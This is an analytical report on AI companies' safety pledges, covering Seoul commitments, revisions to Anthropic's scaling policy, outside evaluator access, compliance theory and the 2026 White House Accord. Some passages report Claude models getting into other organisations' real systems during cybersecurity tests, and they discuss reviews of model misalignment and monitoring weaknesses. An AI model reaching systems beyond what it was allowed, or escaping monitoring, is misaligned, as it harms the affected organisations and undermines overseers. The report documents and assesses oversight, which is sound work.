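METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a running list of these documents. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, it had 11 entries, including a draft from xAI. By December 2025, the number of signatories had grown from 16 to 20, and METR listed 12 policies from them.

| What the signatory had published by December 2025 | Signatories (an asterisk marks those that joined later) |
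|---|---|
| A policy, already on METR's list in March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic*, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| A draft by March 2025 and a final policy in August | xAI |
| A policy, after March 2025 | Nvidia* |
| A related document | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| Nothing that METR counted | 01.AI*, Inflection, MiniMax*, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

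IBM summarised how it already governed AI but published no policy on severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its own devices.

Nobody appears to have made a full count since, but partial updates suggest the total is the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the research group SaferAI finished after February 2026, lists the same six companies as having published nothing. The Future of Life Institute found in June 2026 that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published policy.

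Mistral may well have an unpublished safety framework, because it signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give one to the EU's AI Office. An unpublished framework would be better than none, but it would not keep the Seoul promise to publish one. Mistral objects that the institute's index does not suit downloadable models. That could be a reason to write a different kind of policy, but it does not explain why the company has not published one.

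### Having a policy and committing to act

Counting documents does not distinguish a policy that would stop a dangerous release from one that would not. The Midas Project (2025) made this point nine days after the deadline, when it reported that most of the original signatories had not met every component of the promise. These included Meta, even though it had published a policy.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares what the 12 policies contain. The table combines three of its findings with SaferAI's overall scores. SaferAI graded each policy on 65 criteria it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

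| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025 version) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
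| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the 20 signatories had a policy with all three elements. Cohere had none of them, although METR's count of published policies includes it along with Anthropic.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational, and a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would still score only 54%. SaferAI also helped write G42's policy, which came third.

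Even a "yes" in the table can stand for a weak commitment. When SaferAI graded the promises to halt development, no company got more than 50%, and Google DeepMind, G42 and Microsoft got 25% or less. Meta promises to stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could argue that the promise doesn't apply if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model. METR did not count xAI's policy as having conditions for halting development. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some cases, which permits a shutdown but does not promise one.

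The thresholds are often vague as well. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for setting thresholds in numbers, and many policies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much help to a weapon-maker is meaningful. OpenAI came closer to a measurable threshold for AI that improves itself, which it set at progress equal to a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company may publish its thresholds on time but leave them too vague for outsiders to tell when it should stop.

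### Models released before their safety reports

Other disputes concern what companies publish about each model. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing what a model can do and how its developer tested it. SaferAI considers this a failure to follow through, because xAI had committed in its policy to share evaluation results. xAI published a card in August, and SaferAI reports no reply from the company. xAI's best defence would be that its policy was still a draft when it released the model, but this is weak because the final policy had been due since February.

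Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The Seoul text supports Google on timing, since it requires companies to report their models' capabilities and limitations but not by the day of release. The politicians had the better argument about the purpose of the commitments, because the release was public even though Google called it experimental, and people used the model for about three weeks without that information.

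OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and OpenAI already had more capable models. This defence is therefore plausible, but it depends on OpenAI's own judgment of which models count as frontier.

Some promises have no date. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute that access. An assessor can still judge such a promise by treating each release as a deadline, because a developer cannot give pre-release access to a model it has already released.

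### Telling delay, partial performance and breach apart

To classify a case, an assessor can compare what the company owed on a given day with what it had done by then.

- *Not yet due:* the date has not arrived, or the event that triggers the duty has not happened.
- *Delay:* the company missed the date but later did everything it had promised, in time for it to be useful.
- *Partial performance:* the company did some of what it promised but left out something the text requires.
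- *Breach:* the date has passed and the company has done nothing of the kind, or did it too late to be useful. Doing what it promised not to do is also a breach.

A scorecard should record late and partial performance as failures to comply. They are less serious than doing nothing, because the people who received the promise got some or all of what it was for. Whether lateness matters depends on why there was a date. If a plumber comes on Thursday instead of Tuesday, the tap still gets fixed, but a wedding cake that arrives the day after the wedding is too late for its purpose.

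By this rule, xAI was about six months late with its policy. IBM partly kept its commitment, as did Cohere, whose policy has no thresholds. Mistral and Z.ai were in breach by June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. Publishing a safety report three weeks after a model's release is a delay if the report is meant to inform researchers, but a breach if the company promised it to help customers decide whether to use the model.

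Inflection is a harder case because it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before signing in Seoul and may have had no frontier model for a policy to govern. But the duty to publish had no exception for such companies, and Inflection could have explained its position in a paragraph.

An assessor who cannot tell whether a trigger has occurred should record the result as undetermined. This will often happen with promises to halt, because the company runs the tests and interprets its own thresholds.

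### Anthropic's changing conditions for a pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards that a sufficiently capable model would need. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

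METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy up to July 2026, five of them from 2026. By May 2025 the policy had an exception under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act.

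Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stronger safeguards are among the recommendations, and Anthropic does not promise to adopt them alone. Anthropic must also publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Outside experts must review the risk reports in certain circumstances.

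Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

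### Changes at OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI's first policy, from December 2023, allowed it to deploy a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 version instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the conditions, OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep the overall risk of severe harm from rising, and remain more protective than the other developer.

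Those conditions are less strict than they look, because they can let the least careful developer set the standard for the others. Suppose Alder's safeguards block 99 percent of dangerous requests, and Birch releases an equally capable model that blocks 60 percent. Alder could lower its figure to 61 percent and still be more protective than Birch. It could also argue that the overall risk had not risen, since anyone it used to refuse could have gone to Birch.

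Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. In February 2025 it removed the list. The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In explaining the change, Google said that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead its development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. An outsider could check the old promise by finding out whether Google was building weapons, but the promise of appropriate oversight is harder to check because Google largely decides what is appropriate.

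Some edits attract less attention. Google DeepMind's safety policy once had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. SaferAI found that a later version compared the pace only with "historical rates". When xAI turned its draft into a final policy, it replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. SaferAI found no clear justification for either company's changes. It accepts that a company can simplify a public document while becoming more careful internally, but outsiders cannot tell from the document whether this has happened.

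The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of those reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, which is a good reason to check their conclusion against the policies. The conclusion is easy to check for Anthropic, which announced its change, and harder for OpenAI, whose policy still requires it to halt development at its highest danger level if safeguards are inadequate.

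### What a promise is worth if its maker can rewrite it

thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, after version 3.0, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments could be relied on. They argue that a promise is meant to settle in advance what someone will do when they would rather do something else, so a company that can remove the promise at that point has only described its present policy.

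One argument for rewriting promises is that fixed rules go wrong as people learn more. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were mostly chat programs. By 2026 they could use computers and carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic could have kept the wording of its promise and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply. It says it rejected this because it would have defeated the purpose of the policy. Openly weakening a promise is also easier for others to judge than weakening it through loose definitions.

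Both sides are partly right, because they have different parts of a policy in mind. New knowledge is a good reason to replace a test or move a threshold, but a poor reason to remove the consequence of crossing one. Only one of Anthropic's reasons, the ambiguity of its capability levels, concerns what it had learned about the risk, and it could have responded by writing clearer levels and keeping the promise to pause. Its other reasons concern the disadvantages of acting alone. Those disadvantages are real, but they were foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause is only needed when pausing has disadvantages.

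A policy that a company can rewrite is still useful. Until the company changes it, outsiders can hold the company to the current text, and several American states now do so by law. The company also has to weaken the policy publicly, and it loses some trust when it does. The harder the policy is to change, the more protection it gives. A rule that amendments take effect only after 90 days, and never apply to a model already in training, would let a company correct its mistakes but stop it from rewriting the policy to release a particular model.

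### Four tests for an amendment

People who depend on a promise need notice before it changes so that they can object or make other plans. Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the day it took effect, so they had no time to do either. Even advance notice may not be enough. On Scanlon's account of promising, someone who has deliberately assured others cannot get out of the promise just by warning them. They would have to consent, and the public has no obvious way to do that.

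A company that rewrites a promise should explain both why the old rule was wrong and why it wants a new one. SaferAI contrasts Anthropic's long public explanation with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Competition explains why Google wanted to drop its weapons pledge, but it is not evidence that the pledge was a mistake.

*Timing relative to the trigger.* A change made long before a rule would apply is more likely to be an honest correction than one made just before or after. xAI does worst on this test. Its draft policy set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded for cyberattacks in July 2025, and the final policy, published the next month, omitted them. Anthropic does better, but not by much. It says it rewrote its policy before reaching the higher levels, but also that some models had "clearly approached" its thresholds and that it could not be sure whether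 they had passed them. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model to which it applied its third safety level, it had narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

A change is harder to justify if others relied on the old text. Google adopted its weapons pledge after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some of them may have stayed because of the pledge. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, and that governments drew on the same ideas when they wrote laws. A developer can still change a promise that others relied on, but it should give longer notice or make an exception for those affected. For example, a shop that shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30 should still give 60 days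 to customers who have already paid.

If an amendment does well on these tests, the assessor can score the company against the new text from the day it takes effect. If the company made the change after the trigger, or to avoid it, the old text is the fairer standard. In either case, the old text still applies to conduct before the change.

A company also cannot rewrite a joint pledge by editing its own policy. The Seoul text does allow signatories' approaches to "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly, and this clause covers the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its thresholds. It is more reasonable to read the clause as letting companies change how they measure and reduce risks than as letting them change the promise itself, because otherwise any signatory could cancel the central commitment by publishing an explanation. On this narrower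 reading, Anthropic's Seoul promise still stands after version 3.0, and the company will break it if it develops or deploys such a model.

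## What public records cannot show: private conduct and cause

Outsiders can see whether a company has published a safety policy, but they usually can't see whether the company follows it. In Seoul, Anthropic promised not to train a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. If it broke that promise, the first evidence would be in the company's internal test results and messages. Even an assessor who read all of them would have to work out whether the company would have behaved the same way without the pledge.

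### Ranking the evidence about private conduct

Five kinds of evidence bear on what a company does in private. The table runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Source | What it can establish | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | What the company is willing to say it did | The company, which chooses the facts and the wording |
| Document, such as a policy or test report | What the company had decided or recorded by a certain date | The company, unless a law or court forces it to disclose |
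| Staff account | What one person saw, including warnings that managers ignored | The employee, who may fear dismissal or a lawsuit |
| Outside test | What a model does under the tester's conditions | The tester, though the company decides who may test an unreleased model |
| Audit with internal access | Whether practice matched the promise, within the audit's scope | The auditor and the company, under the terms they negotiate |

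How sources of evidence rank depends on the question. A test of a model's biology knowledge is not evidence of how well the company protects the model's weights, and an employee on the security team might know more about that than an auditor examining something else.

A company's statement deserves more weight when it is embarrassing, but an honest statement can still be wrong. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth that September. Assembling records to share with METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had led Anthropic to notice that its first search missed some transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

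Staff can describe things that no published document would contain. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" (quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). He was well placed to know how OpenAI wrote those reports, but his general judgement is weaker evidence about any particular promise. To assess a particular promise, an assessor would want to know what he saw and when.

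Speaking to outsiders can also be risky. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this, and OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concerns *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at causing harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the catastrophic harm misalignment might cause.

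Three METR researchers assessed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They relied solely on the internal version of the report, did not have an employee's access to Anthropic's systems or staff, and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but kept its conclusions.

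METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

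The summary "METR agrees that the risk is low" would therefore be accurate but misleading. A model that is safe because it can't do much harm may have a more capable successor within months. The review is also weak evidence that Anthropic has kept a promise to maintain adequate safeguards, since METR's agreement did not rest mainly on those safeguards.

An assessor should record the conclusion and the strength of the evidence separately, as an earlier review shows. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim based on the report alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own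 tests, suggested that the model could not do the work.

METR had much deeper access for its next review of that subject. It analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company can be right about the overall danger but late to recognise that one of its own thresholds has been crossed.

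Readers could not check all of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that "most informed" METR's conclusions about risk, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was free to disclose the redactions, so readers know that some evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence contains.

### The promise to admit outside evaluators

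On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". SE Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge in full in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* The evaluators were to verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. They would have desks, badges, laptops and permissions "mostly comparable" to those of internal risk teams, according to International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

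The companies and evaluators then had to negotiate what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

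Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive the promised access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also describes two lower tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

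Anthropic has therefore begun to keep its promise, but it's too early to say whether the access will be "ongoing". Neither of METR's autumn reviews came from the new arrangement. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under earlier terms, and an Anthropic co-founder said publicly that the study of automated research was also separate from the arrangement. An assessor who attributed those reviews to the September pledge would be crediting it with work that had already started.

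OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise that OpenAI would match a pledge made by Amodei. The projects are short and cover agreed topics. METR will examine misbehaviour in one large training run, and Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the first task Amodei listed in his pledge.

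OpenAI has so far only partly kept Altman's promise. He set no date, and OpenAI plans further work with Transluce in early 2027, so it could still do the rest. OpenAI presented the November agreements as part of its duties under the Accord, which also promises outside review. The agreements may satisfy the Accord, but keeping that weaker promise doesn't reduce Altman's earlier one.

### Who decides what the public learns

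Evaluators may be allowed to see much more than they can publish. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot in the summer that gave outsiders deep access at OpenAI. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.

| Evaluation in 2026 | Access | Company's control over publication | May evaluators disclose redactions? |
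|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | One escorted researcher from each; code, documents and some staff | Public summary only, which OpenAI could redact | No |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October | Internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact | METR stated that there were none |
| METR on automated research at Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Yes |
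| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Close to an employee's | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand | Yes, and METR may dispute them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people for four months; selected models, data and staff | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Yes |

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing anything it learned only from talking to employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also limits the use of staff accounts, which are often the first sign that a written procedure isn't being followed. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

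The right to publish is less useful if the evaluator depends on the company. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate and should not depend on them financially or operationally. But Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing Anthropic, but it would still have a commercial reason to avoid a damaging report. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

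METR accepts no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees, but it does accept free access to models. It is funded by donations and raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

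Anthropic's October terms address only part of this criticism. METR can now publish findings the company dislikes, but six people cannot follow everything a large developer does, and Anthropic chose them. Payment matters less than it may seem, because companies also pay their financial auditors. But the law requires financial audits and sets rules for who may carry them out, so a company can't avoid scrutiny by ending the contract. Until a similar law covers AI evaluators, an assessor should give most weight to findings the evaluator published even though the company had a reason to suppress them.

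### Why full compliance may mean little

If a company promises only what it already does, it can comply fully without the pledge having any effect. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Governments mostly keep their treaties even though penalties are rare, and other scholars had concluded from this that penalties don't matter much. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that governments may comply because they prefer shallow treaties, which require little change from what they would have done anyway. A deeper treaty usually gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement. High compliance with shallow treaties is therefore not evidence that governments would keep deep ones without penalties.

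The repeated game used earlier for arms control illustrates this. If each side notices cheating after one round, restraint can last only if each gives the next round a weight of at least (T−R)/(T−P), where T is the payoff from cheating, R from mutual restraint and P from no restraint. If a shallow pledge raises the payoff from P=1 to R=1.2, and a cheat could get T=1.3, the required weight is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. A deep pledge with the earlier payoffs of R=3 and T=5 is worth far more to both sides, but it requires a weight of 0.5. In this example, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, which is plausible for slowing AI development but need not be true of every pledge.

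Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes had set out the opposing view in *On Compliance* (1993). On their *managerial* account, governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. When they fail, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, they lack the money or skill to comply, or the necessary changes take time. Chayes and Chayes argued that in such cases better reporting, help with compliance and discussion of disputes do more good than punishment. They also thought that negotiating a treaty can change what governments want, so a state that complies willingly may do so partly because of the treaty.

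Both accounts fit some AI pledges. Vague wording explains why nobody could say whether companies had "empowered" their safety teams, and a small developer may lack the security staff to protect its model weights against a capable thief. Advice would help with either problem. But Downs, Rocke and Barsoom have the better argument about a promise to pause while rivals continue. Advice would not help much there, because a company can understand the promise, have the means to keep it, and still lose by doing so.

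To estimate depth, an assessor can compare the pledge with what the company was doing just before it signed, and ask what keeping it has cost. In a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei lists steps that he says were commercially expensive for Anthropic. For example, the company had a powerful group of models in February 2026 but withheld them from general release until June while it strengthened its safeguards against hacking. It also accepted filters for biological weapons that block some legitimate research.

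These examples suggest that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. An example establishes the depth of a pledge only if the pledge required the step and Anthropic would not have taken it otherwise. Amodei also estimated the cost himself, and thezvi thinks that other considerations forced the company to act as it did in several cases.

### Whether pledges change companies or select them

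Signatories may behave better than other companies because signing changed them, or because companies that already behaved well were more willing to sign. Political scientists have debated the same problem about Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules. Governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports.

Beth Simmons (2000) found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to impose such restrictions, even after allowing for their economic circumstances. She concluded that the legal commitment influenced them. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the IMF had encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before accepting the article, so those that accepted were a selected group. When she modelled the decision to accept, including causes that researchers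 could not observe directly, most of the apparent effect disappeared.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year. They agreed that selection was a problem but dealt with it by *matching*, which means comparing governments that signed with similar governments that did not. They still found an effect. Matching works if the researchers have measured every important difference between signatories and the rest. Von Stein's method allows for unmeasured differences, but its results depend on assumptions about how those differences are distributed. Neither side could fully test its assumptions, which is a reason for caution about both results.

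A pledge can be useful even if it only affects which developers sign and not how they behave. If careless developers refuse to sign because they could not keep the promise, customers can learn something about a developer from whether it signed. But this works only if signing would hurt a careless company, and signing a vague pledge that nobody checks would do it almost no harm.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

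Responsible Care is a close precedent for AI pledges. The American chemical industry's trade association adopted it in the late 1980s, after the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India, when gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. Members had to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with the public. In its early years the programme had no outside certification and no effective penalty for members that ignored the codes.

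Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the effect of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They tracked more than 3,000 American facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that companies had to report to the government. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox suggested that some companies had joined for the reputation while leaving the work to others.

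Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger accounted more fully for which companies chose to join. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study published the same year, they found that membership reduced industrial accidents by more than two thirds.

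The accident study is evidence that pledges without penalties can work. One likely reason the results differ for accidents and legal emissions is that an explosion destroys the company's own property and makes the news, whereas the harm from legal emissions falls mostly on other people and attracts less attention. AI pledges may follow a similar pattern, because companies have more reason to prevent failures that embarrass them in front of customers than to spend money preventing harm that would fall on strangers or might never be traced to them.

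Another problem with the pollution data is that companies reported their own emissions. If members became more honest after joining, their figures would have looked worse even if their plants had become cleaner. Likewise, a developer that starts reporting every safety incident would look worse than one that reports none.

### What a fair comparison would need

The first companies to sign the 2023 White House commitments scored 69 percent on average, while the second group scored about 45 percent. Both groups signed, so comparing them cannot show what effect signing had. The first group's two-month head start is unlikely to explain the gap, since the scores are based on what companies had published by the end of 2024.

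The groups differed from the beginning. The White House started with the leading developers, which were large companies with established safety research. Wang and colleagues found that the six highest scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body. Inflection, the one early signatory outside the forum, scored below the average of the later group. Size, resources and prior interest in safety could account for the whole gap between the groups' scores.

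A better comparison would follow signatories and non-signatories from before the pledge until after it. Suppose that researchers record how many new models came with a published safety test, and get these invented results:

| Group | Year before the pledge | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| Non-signatories | 20% | 40% | +20 points |

Signatories led non-signatories by 40 points in the second year, having improved by 30 points since the first. Both figures exaggerate the pledge's effect, because signatories were ahead to begin with and the whole industry was improving. Non-signatories improved by 20 points, and subtracting that from the signatories' improvement gives an estimated effect of 30 − 20 = 10 points. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that, without the pledge, both groups would have improved by the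 same number of points.

An earlier year of data can test that assumption. If signatories had risen from 30 to 50 percent in the year before the pledge, while non-signatories rose from 10 to 20, the gap between them would already have been growing by ten points a year. Another ten-point increase in the gap after the pledge could not then be credited to the pledge. Other factors could also distort the comparison.

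| Problem | Example | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories prepare early | They start publishing tests while still negotiating the pledge | Too low |
| Non-signatories copy them | Customers begin to expect tests from everyone | Too low |
| There is little room to improve | Signatories already publish tests for 95% of models | Too low |
| Something else affects one group | A new law covers only large developers, most of which signed | Too high |
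| Weak members disappear | A signatory that never published tests closes down | Too high |
| Only disclosure changes | Signatories publish tests they used to run privately | Too high, if the aim was more testing |
| There are few cases | Each group releases ten models a year, so ten points is one model | Could be chance |

There are so few frontier developers that statistics may never show whether a particular pledge worked. Evaluators with internal access could look for more direct evidence by checking when a company approved the budget for a new safety test, what reasons its managers gave at the time, and whether anyone had proposed cancelling the test before the pledge made cancelling it awkward. If managers approved the money in March and nobody suggested the pledge until May, the pledge did not cause the decision. Records from the time are more useful than later explanations, since a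 company may credit a pledge for something it had already decided to do.

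## A full assessment: the White House Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is convenient to assess in full because it takes about two minutes to read and its first deadlines fall within weeks. The assessment covers everything from whether the accord is an agreement to what would show that it had changed anything.

### What the text contains

President Trump posted the Accord on his Truth Social network on 29 September 2026, after a lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives. It has 308 words, by the count in AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term in the Accord's title does not mean AI that surpasses people. The Accord concerns the frontier models that companies are training and selling now.

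Most of the wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories begin by stating their belief that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. They then call for four "layers of controls and audits":

1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the aims their developer intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
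2. *An internal team.* This team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. *An external auditor or evaluator.* An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
4. *A board committee.* An independent committee of directors receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It also has to ensure that problems get fixed.

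The companies also say they "will meet regularly" to establish safety standards and best practices, and that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Whether or not the law requires the controls and audits, they say, "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

Six executives signed with Trump: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD attended without signing, as did Microsoft's chief executive, according to Hindustan Times. The Accord therefore lacks two large developers that made the July 2023 commitments, Amazon and Microsoft, but includes xAI, which never made them.

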